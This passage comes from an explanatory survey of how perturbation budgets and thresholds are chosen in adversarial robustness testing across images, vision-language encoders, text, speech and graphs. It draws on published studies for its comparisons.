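The critique has had some influence. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025), a comparison of image classifiers, cites it and uses weaker attacks, partly because AutoAttack reduced the accuracy of nearly all models without adversarial training to below 10%. But AutoAttack remains the standard tool of RobustBench, as *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) notes. Lorenz and colleagues give good reasons not to use a CIFAR-10 score to predict how a camera system will perform, but their reasons to stop ranking defences with the test are weaker.

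### Comparing architectures at one budget

A convolutional network such as ResNet-50 combines neighbouring pixels, layer by layer. A vision transformer divides the picture into patches and combines information from all of them at every layer. Around 2021, several researchers reported that transformers withstand attacks better than convolutional networks. In *Are Transformers More Robust Than CNNs?* (2021), Bai, Mei and colleagues objected that these comparisons had set ResNet-50, with about 25 million parameters, against a transformer with 86 million, and had trained the two models with different methods.

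ResNet-50 and DeiT-S, a transformer with 22 million parameters, have almost the same accuracy on unperturbed images. Without adversarial training, DeiT-S kept 22.1% accuracy under AutoAttack and ResNet-50 kept 17.8% at a perturbation budget of 0.001, about a quarter of the smallest step in an 8-bit image. At the customary budget of 4/255, both fell to 0%, so the test could no longer distinguish them.

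Bai and colleagues then trained both networks adversarially at 4/255:

| Network | Activation function | Unperturbed images | PGD, 100 steps | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | ReLU | 66.8% | 32.3% | 26.4% |
| ResNet-50 | GELU | 67.4% | 40.3% | 35.5% |
| DeiT-S | GELU | 66.5% | 40.3% | 35.5% |

The activation function determines how each unit responds to its input. ReLU has a sharp corner at zero, whereas GELU is smooth, and this smoothness helps adversarial training. Replacing ReLU with GELU alone closed the transformer's nine-point lead.

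Even in this comparison, Bai and colleagues trained the transformer, DeiT-S, and ResNet-50 differently. DeiT-S kept only about 4% accuracy under attack until they introduced its data augmentation (random changes to the training pictures) gradually. With ResNet-50's training method, DeiT-S trained stably but lost 8.4 points under PGD. ResNet-50's training collapsed with DeiT-S's optimiser. Using the same settings for both would therefore have handicapped one of them. It is fairer to put equal effort into tuning each architecture and to report the settings used.

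#### Training can matter more than architecture

*EasyRobust* (2025), a software toolkit for training robust models, improved ResNet-50's accuracy under AutoAttack by 6.3 and 8.7 points over two faster adversarial training methods. A small transformer gained 3.7 points over an earlier version. Transformers still outperformed convolutional networks in the toolkit's comparison, which excludes very large models because robustness tends to grow with size.

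In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026), four ImageNet models were all trained with a perturbation budget of 4/255, but ResNet-101 had a shorter schedule, a different optimiser and weaker augmentation than the other three, so a gap between it and the others can't be put down to architecture alone. Another of the four, ViT-B/16, kept 49.7% accuracy under AutoAttack, 14 points more than DeiT-S in the tests by Bai and colleagues. Both are transformers, but they differ in size and training.

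The ranking of architectures by robustness can also depend on attack settings. *Adversarial Robustness of Discriminative Self-Supervised Learning in Vision* (2025) compares networks trained without labels. With the DINO training method, the transformer scored 51.4% and the ResNet 24.7% under one setting of a single-step attack, but under another setting the transformer scored 1.0% and the ResNet 5.7%. With the MoCo training method, the ResNet scored higher under both settings.

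Gradient masking also distorts comparisons between architectures, because an attack may work well on one and get stuck on another. The same budget then doesn't test both equally severely. In *Closed-Loop Bidirectional Prompting for Adversarial Robustness of Vision Language Models* (2026), accuracy on a set of pet photographs fell from 85.2% to 54.9% as the number of PGD restarts rose from one to eight. A tester therefore has to increase the attack effort separately for each model until that model's accuracy levels off.

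#### Vision-language encoders

Researchers haven't settled on one perturbation budget for CLIP and similar encoders. *Finetune Like You Pretrain* (2026) reports 33.6% robustness for its CLIP model under AutoAttack at 1/255, averaged over 14 datasets. *ReACT-CLIP* (2026) tests a defence at 1, 4, 8 and 16/255, but builds every attack against the undefended encoder, so its score at 4/255 isn't comparable with that of a model whose attacker knew the defence.

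*Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026) changes only the encoder in LLaVA, a model that answers questions about pictures. With ordinary CLIP, LLaVA's score for describing photographs fell from 121 to 13 under perturbations of 4/255 and to 6 at 8/255. With an adversarially trained encoder called Sim-CLIP, the score started lower, at 107, but fell only to 61 and 38 at the same sizes.

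The ranking of encoders may depend on the task. The results in *Dual Adversarial Fine-tuning for Enhancing Robustness of Large Vision Language Model* (2026) imply that, at a perturbation size of 8/255, FARE scores 6.2 points higher than TeCoA on captioning but 0.8 points lower on question answering. Both encoders are robust versions of CLIP. A threshold chosen for captioning therefore needs to be checked again before it is used for question answering.

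Models with the same architecture can still differ in other ways. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) compares four CLIP models of the same design trained on different data, and finds that each is vulnerable to different attacks. *Does Target Alignment Mean Target Recovery?* (2026) compares CLIP models with SigLIP, a similar encoder, but acknowledges that the two differ in training objective, scale and method, so the comparison can't identify a cause.

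### Moving a threshold to a new test

Suppose a tester wants to apply CIFAR-10's budget of 8/255 to images of 224 by 224 pixels. The budget stays at 8/255 if the tester keeps the change per value the same, but falls to one seventh of that, about 1.1/255, if the tester uses the √d rule to keep the expected damage to an undefended network the same.

Whether to use a smaller budget at higher resolution depends on what the test is for. If the budget represents what an attacker can do or how large a sensor fault can be, it should stay the same unless those limits change with resolution. A lower robust accuracy is then a real result. A smaller budget makes sense only for comparing training methods at a similar level of difficulty, not for making a high-resolution system pass.

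| What changes | What to hold fixed | What to set or measure again |
|---|---|---|
| Dataset | Norm, pixel scale and attack settings | The budget at which people still give the original label, and the pass mark |
| Image size | The attacker's abilities or the expected disturbance | ℓ1 and ℓ2 budgets, and the point at which the attack acts |
| Normalisation | The budget on the 0-to-1 scale | The budget in the code's units and the clipping limits |
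| File or number format | The order of attacking, rounding and testing | Attack success on the saved picture |
| Architecture | Budget, test images, training data, training budget and approximate model size | Training settings for each architecture, and the steps and restarts each attack needs |
| Task | The perturbed part of the input and the attacker's knowledge | The failure criterion and the pass mark |

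If the models being compared already exist, the tester usually can't match their training. The comparison can then help someone choose between those models, but it can't show which architecture is more robust.

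## How are budgets set for text, speech and graphs?

Text edits are discrete: a word must be kept or replaced, and can't change by a small fraction as a colour value can change by 1/255. The size of an edit also poorly predicts its effect on meaning. Replacing "summer's" with "winter's" in "Shall I compare thee to a summer's day?" changes the question, whereas readers still recognise the line with two words badly misspelt. Graph edits are also discrete, because a link between two points either exists or doesn't. Sound is numerical, like a picture, but people hear some changes more easily than others of the same size.

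### Limits on the number of edits

The simplest text budget counts edits. Edit distance is the smallest number of character insertions, deletions or replacements needed to turn one text into another, often divided by the length of the text. Other budgets cap the share of tokens that an attack can change, where tokens are the words and word fragments that a language model processes. In *How Perturbations Propagate* (2026), a budget of p allows changes at pN of a text's N tokens, rounded down, so 10% allows five changes in a text of 57 tokens. For each token that the attack replaces, a control puts a random token in the same position, much like the noise controls for pictures.

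A cap on edits makes sense for spelling mistakes, but it doesn't ensure that the meaning stays the same, since adding the single word "not" can reverse it. A large edit may also leave the meaning unchanged. *perturber* (2026), a tool that rewords test questions, used a language model to judge 313 pairs of original and altered questions. The median edit distance was 0.13 for character edits and up to 0.52 for rewrites by a language model, yet the judge still rated the paired questions as equivalent. The tool therefore uses edit distance only to confirm that the wording has changed, and uses the judge to check the meaning.

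### Similarity thresholds from human surveys

Attacks that swap synonyms usually limit similarity instead. A model turns each word or sentence into a list of numbers, called an embedding, which places related meanings close together. The usual measure is the cosine of the angle θ between two embeddings u and v. If both have length 1, then

‖u − v‖² = 2 − 2 cos θ

so a minimum cosine is equivalent to a maximum distance. A minimum of 0.5 allows a distance of 1.00, while 0.9 allows 0.45 and 0.98 allows 0.20. These are distances inside a model, and only readers can tell which of them preserve the meaning.

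Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020), in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, asked readers about two attacks, TextFooler and GeneticAttack, which replace words with near-synonyms until a classifier gives a wrong answer. TextFooler required a cosine of at least 0.5 between the old and new words, and GeneticAttack used a threshold of 0.75. The study went as follows:

1. For each combination of attack and dataset, ten online workers rated 100 successful attacks. They saw both passages and said how far they agreed that the changes preserved the original meaning, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The researchers set 4, "agree", as the minimum average.
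2. TextFooler averaged 3.28 and GeneticAttack 2.70, so neither passed.
3. Workers then judged pairs of single words. From their answers the team chose a minimum word cosine of 0.9.
4. With that limit in place, the team generated new attacks at sentence cosines from 0.95 to 0.99 and had ten workers rate 100 examples at each level. At 0.98, the workers agreed on average that the meaning was the same.
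5. The team added a grammar checker and ran TextFooler's search again with all three limits.

| Dataset | Meaning rating, before | Meaning rating, after | Attack success, before | Attack success, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB (film reviews) | 3.41 | 4.06 | 85.0% | 13.9% |
| Yelp (business reviews) | 3.05 | 3.94 | 93.2% | 5.3% |
| MR (sentences from film reviews) | 3.37 | 4.18 | 86.6% | 10.6% |
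| SNLI (pairs of sentences) | – | – | 94.5% | 7.2% |
| MNLI (pairs of sentences) | – | – | 95.1% | 14.8% |

The attack's success rate fell by 71 to 88 percentage points, mostly because of the word limit. On IMDB, success rose from 13.9% to 45.0% without the sentence limit, but to 87.1% without the word limit, slightly above the original attack. The sentence threshold of 0.98 therefore had almost no effect by itself on these reviews, presumably because one new word barely changes the embedding of a long text. On the much shorter MR sentences, success without the word limit was only 52.9%, so a sentence threshold that suits one length of text may be far too loose for another. The threshold is also specific to its encoder, so the 0.98 can't be compared with TextFooler's earlier sentence limit, which used a different one.

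Differing limits had also distorted a comparison between attacks. TextFooler's published success rate was higher than GeneticAttack's because its limits were looser. When Morris and colleagues ran both search methods under TextFooler's limits on the MR movie-review dataset, GeneticAttack's search had a success rate of 95.0%, compared with 91.1% for TextFooler's.

The new thresholds are much better grounded than the old ones, but they aren't accurate to two decimal places. At the 0.98 threshold, an average of only 5.6 of the ten workers chose the most common of the five answers, and individual examples can still fail when the average rating is 4. The surveys also don't show how many acceptable synonyms the limit of 0.9 rejects. The low success rates mean that these classifiers withstood this kind of search within strict limits. A search over whole paraphrases might succeed more often.

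The survey's wording also affects the answers. Morris and colleagues warn that people asked whether two sentences are "similar" tend to say yes when most of the words match, even if the meaning has changed.

#### Same meaning or same label?

Changing a text's meaning doesn't always change the correct answer. A hostile film review is still hostile if it complains about the music instead of the acting. Replacing "wherefore" with "why" keeps the meaning but changes the correct answer for a classifier that tells modern English from Shakespeare's.

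*How do humans perceive adversarial text?* (2023) tested whether people still recognise the original sentiment of a text after an attack. Its 378 participants gave the correct sentiment for 88.78% of original texts and 71.86% of attacked ones, and their accuracy was significantly lower than on the originals for five of the nine attacks. Attacked texts that no longer convey their original sentiment to readers are the counterpart of invalid adversarial images. *Preserving Semantics in Textual Adversarial Attacks* (2022) corrects for such cases by estimating a "real" success rate from human judgements. If an attack fools a model on 80% of sentences but only a quarter of those keep their meaning, its real success rate is 20%.

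#### Can any threshold separate good edits from bad ones?

A similarity threshold works only if harmless edits move the embedding less than harmful ones do. *Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines* (2026) turns this into a test. For a text x with embedding E(x), the tester lists some edits that keep the meaning and some that change it, then computes

Δ² = (smallest ‖E(x′) − E(x)‖² among harmful edits) − (largest ‖E(x′) − E(x)‖² among harmless edits)

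Let Δ² be the smallest squared embedding distance from the original text to a listed edit that changes its meaning, minus the largest to a listed edit that preserves it. If Δ² is positive, any threshold between those two distances separates the listed edits, but it may not separate others. Suppose a paraphrase has a cosine similarity of 0.95 with the original and a version with "not" added has 0.97. For unit-length embeddings, the squared distances are 0.10 and 0.06, so Δ² is −0.04 and every threshold that admits the paraphrase also admits the negation. The tester then needs a different encoder or a human check.

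*Distance-to-Distance Ratio* (Qureshi, Rice and Wolpert, 2026) tests similarity measures by replacing one to three words of a sentence with synonyms or with random words, then checking how well each measure separates the synonym replacements from the random ones. The paper's own measure, which compares embeddings before and after the model has taken context into account, separated them better than the usual measures.

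### Limits for language models

A tester who rewords questions for a language model can base the limit on whether each question keeps the same answer. *Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) allows an edit if it leaves the expected answer the same and removes nothing needed to find it. A language model checked 100 samples of each type of edit on each benchmark, and three experts labelled 35 samples each of the riskiest types, such as typos and merged words. In 99.8% of the judged cases, the edit kept all the crucial information. The rule depends only on the questions and answers, so it is the same for every model. Even within this limit, a single type of edit changed the ranking of models in 63% of cases.

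#### How improbable may the input be?

Perplexity measures how unlikely a text is under a language model. If the model gives each token a probability of 1/100 based on the preceding tokens, the perplexity is 100. Models give different perplexities for the same text, so a cut-off of 1,000 would be stricter with some models than with others.

Boreiko, Panfilov and colleagues (2024), in *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks*, avoid this by counting how often pairs of tokens occur in a fixed collection of about a trillion tokens. For a window of W tokens,

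perplexity = [ 1/P(w₂|w₁) × 1/P(w₃|w₂) × … × 1/P(w_W|w_W₋₁) ]^(1/(W−1))

where P(w₂|w₁) is the share of occurrences of w₁ that w₂ follows. They use windows of eight tokens and a cut-off of 38,276, which they chose so that 99.9% of natural text in a separate sample passes. About the same share of prompts from another dataset also passed. The limit is generous, but it has a clear meaning, and a given text passes or fails regardless of which model is under test.

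A single perplexity cut-off doesn't carry over between languages. When Boreiko and colleagues translated 300 English requests, the filter rejected 29.0% of them in German, 37.7% in French and 68.7% in Finnish, compared with 0.3% in English and none in Chinese. It would be fairer to set a separate cut-off for each language at the same 99.9% pass rate. A perplexity limit also restricts only how odd the text is, so a fluent sentence can pass even if it means something entirely different from the original.

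#### How far may the internal representation move?

Some methods perturb a model's embeddings or inner-layer activations instead of the text. The budget is then a distance, but its scale differs between models. If the internal vectors have a typical length of 10 in one model and 100 in another, a budget of 1 is a 10% change in the first and a 1% change in the second. *Efficient Safety Alignment of Language Models via Latent Personality Traits* (2026) set its training budget on Qwen3-8B and reused it unchanged for other model families. It reports that the benefit levels off beyond an ℓ2 radius of 1, so the exact value may not matter much for training. An unscaled radius would be hard to defend in a test that compares models.

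The distance between tokens is a natural unit for text budgets. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) measured the ℓ∞ distance from each of the 30,522 tokens in a small model, BERT-tiny, to its nearest neighbour. The smallest distance was 0.030 and the median was 0.106. The paper's budgets, 0.001 to 0.002, are only 3–7% of the smallest distance. They are too small to cover replacing any token with another, so a model could pass the test and still fail when a single word changes.

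In *Small Data, Big Noise*, Cohen, Simai and Shaham (2026) measured how real errors, such as typos and deleted words, shift sentence embeddings. They found small shifts spread evenly over many values, which suits an ℓ∞ limit. They chose the budget, 0.0001, by trying several sizes in training and keeping the one that worked best. This budget doesn't cover every typo. A misspelling can split "reactivate" from one token into three, and they acknowledge that such edits fall outside the region they train on.

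Fu and Barez (2025), in *Same Question, Different Words*, limit the effect of the shift rather than its size. Their training method looks for the largest shift δ in a hidden layer that satisfies

|J(δ) − J(0)| ≤ ε

where J is the model's loss on the reference response. Paraphrases usually raise this loss only slightly, so the cap is meant to keep the meaning intact. Loss is easier to compare between models than hidden distances are. As a limit for testing, though, it would be circular, because a shift that makes the model much worse at producing the right response breaks the limit and wouldn't count.

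They measured how far each of ten paraphrases of 100 questions moved the hidden state of one model. A tester could therefore express a budget in another unit, as a multiple of the typical distance between paraphrases, measured separately for each model. Distance would still be a rough guide to damage, since its rank correlation with the loss of quality under the worst paraphrase was only 0.36.

### Speech and the signal-to-noise ratio

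Speech reaches a model as a list of numbers, so ℓp budgets apply directly. Many audio tests use the signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) instead, which relates the perturbation to the level of the speech:

SNR = 10 log₁₀(P_speech / P_noise) = 20 log₁₀(A_speech / A_noise)

P is the average power, A is the root-mean-square amplitude, and the ratio is in decibels (dB). A higher signal-to-noise ratio means a smaller perturbation relative to the speech. If the speech has an amplitude of 0.1 and the budget is 30 dB, the noise can have an amplitude of up to 0.1 / 10^(30/20), or about 0.00316. In a three-second recording with 16,000 values a second, that is an ℓ2 length of 0.00316 × √48,000, or about 0.69. A fixed noise amplitude of 0.01 gives 20 dB for this speaker but only 9.5 dB for a quieter one with an amplitude of 0.03.

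Two perturbations with the same signal-to-noise ratio can sound very different. The ear is much more sensitive at around 3,000 Hz than at 50 Hz, so a hiss can be obvious when a low hum of equal power is inaudible. Turning up the volume leaves the ratio unchanged but can make faint noise audible. Loud sounds also mask quieter ones that are close to them in pitch and time, so noise is easier to hear in a pause than during a vowel.

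An average over the recording hides this last effect. For example, if one second of speech with a power of 100 is followed by one second of near-silence with a power of 0.01, and steady noise with a power of 0.5 is added throughout, the overall signal-to-noise ratio is 20 dB. The ratio is 23 dB during the speech but −17 dB in the pause, where the noise is 50 times as powerful as the recording.

Huang and Toda (2026), in *Attacking UTMOS*, show how listeners can supply the missing scale. UTMOS is a network that rates the quality of recorded speech from 1 to 5. The researchers tried to lower its rating while keeping the speech sounding good, and penalised the attack for moving away from the original instead of setting a fixed budget. They perturbed the sound wave itself, a spectrogram (a map of pitch over time), or the compressed code of EnCodec, an audio compression network. Random noise served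 as the baseline. Fourteen people then rated ten recordings of each kind. These are some of the results:

| Recording | UTMOS rating | Listeners' rating |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 4.30 | 4.46 |
| Random noise, amplitude 0.01 | 2.51 | 2.01 |
| Attack on the sound wave, stronger penalty | 3.12 | 3.61 |
| Attack on the spectrogram, weaker penalty | 1.35 | 1.96 |
| Attack on the EnCodec code, stronger penalty | 2.01 | 3.50 |

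Listeners rated the noisy recordings and the attacked spectrograms almost equally, at about 2, but UTMOS rated the attacked ones 1.2 points lower than the noisy ones. Because listeners heard similar quality in both, the comparison separates the effect of the attack from that of ordinary degradation. Listeners also rated every attacked version significantly below the original, which shows that the attacks were audible.

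Huang and Toda also reversed the attack, ruining the sound while keeping the UTMOS rating high, and this was much easier. They measured the damage with PESQ, an older quality measure that closely matched the listeners' ratings in the other experiment. These recordings would count as successes under a budget that only requires a model's output to stay the same.

### Edge budgets for graphs

A graph consists of points, called nodes, and the edges that link them. In a citation network, for example, the nodes are papers, the edges are citations, and a graph neural network predicts each paper's subject from its text and its neighbours. Testers usually limit how many edges an attacker may add or remove, which is an ℓ0 budget.

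A budget set as a small percentage of a graph's edges can still be very large for a single node. Cora, a common citation dataset, has 5,278 edges, so a 5% budget allows 263 changes, and an attacker may use them all on a paper with two citations. People cannot easily tell from the result whether the paper's subject should now be different.

Gosch, Sturm and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting Robustness in Graph Machine Learning*, avoided this problem by using synthetic graphs, for which they could calculate each node's correct label. Each graph had 1,000 nodes in two classes. The chance of an edge was 0.63% between nodes of the same class and 0.15% between nodes of different classes. The researchers chose these values to resemble Cora, and a typical node had about three edges to its own class and one to the other. Each node also had features, which the researchers made more or less informative.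 A node's correct label is its most probable class given the features and edges, which can differ from the class used to generate it.

An edge is 4.2 times as likely within a class as between classes. If the features are uninformative, a node with three neighbours in class A and one in class B belongs to A with odds of 4.2² to 1, or about 18 to 1. Connecting the node to two more nodes in class B makes the odds even, and connecting it to a third makes B more likely by 4.2 to 1. A model that still answers A after all three edges are added is wrong, but a standard robustness test would count its unchanged answer as a success.

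The researchers added 1,000 test nodes, one at a time, to each of ten graphs per setting, and linked each to nodes of the other class. The table shows the share of nodes whose correct label changed:

| Edges added | Features alone give 51% accuracy | 68% | 83% | 93% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14.3% | 9.1% | 4.4% | 1.9% | 0.2% |
| 2 | 35.9% | 25.7% | 14.1% | 6.2% | 0.7% |
| 3 | 58.5% | 46.8% | 28.8% | 14.3% | 1.7% |
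| 4 | 76.5% | 66.6% | 47.0% | 25.7% | 3.4% |
| As many as the node already has | 75.7% | 55.4% | 39.6% | 21.9% | 3.2% |
| Two more than it already has | 100% | 99.4% | 80.5% | 51.7% | 9.1% |

No single limit on added edges is safe for all graphs. Adding three edges changes almost half of the labels when node features alone give 68% accuracy, but under 2% when the features almost determine the label. Scaling the budget to a node's existing number of edges doesn't solve the problem either.

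#### Over-robustness

Gosch and colleagues call a model over-robust at a node if it classifies the original correctly, an allowed perturbation changes the correct label, and the model keeps its old answer. The certified MNIST network that ignored changes people could see made the same kind of error. To measure it, they compute

over-robustness = 1 − R_valid / R

R is the number of edge changes a model withstands without changing its prediction for a node, divided by the node's number of edges and averaged over all nodes. R_valid counts only changes that don't alter the correct label. Suppose every node has four edges, and the model's prediction stays the same through six changes but the correct label stays the same through only three. Then R is 1.5 and R_valid is 0.75, so half of the measured robustness is over-robustness, where the model keeps its prediction even though the correct label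 has changed.

In one setting, the budget equalled the node's number of edges and the features alone gave 59% accuracy. Over-robustness then made up 30.3% of a standard graph network's robustness under a weak attack, which links a node to the most similar nodes of the other class, and 11.4% under Nettack, a stronger attack. The share is lower under Nettack because a prediction that changes sooner is less likely to persist after the node's true class has changed. Counting only valid perturbations left the ranking of models unchanged under strong attacks but could change it considerably under weak ones.

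Edge attacks cannot change the predictions of a network that ignores edges, so such a network gets a perfect conventional robustness score but also the highest over-robustness. Combining the standard network with label propagation, which spreads known labels along edges, cut over-robustness from 30.3% to 20.9% without lowering accuracy.

The evidence from real graphs is indirect. On Cora-ML, a version of the citation dataset, the median paper with a single edge kept its predicted subject through more than ten edge changes. Nobody knows the correct subject after that many changes, so Gosch and colleagues conjecture that the most resistant predictions are over-robust.
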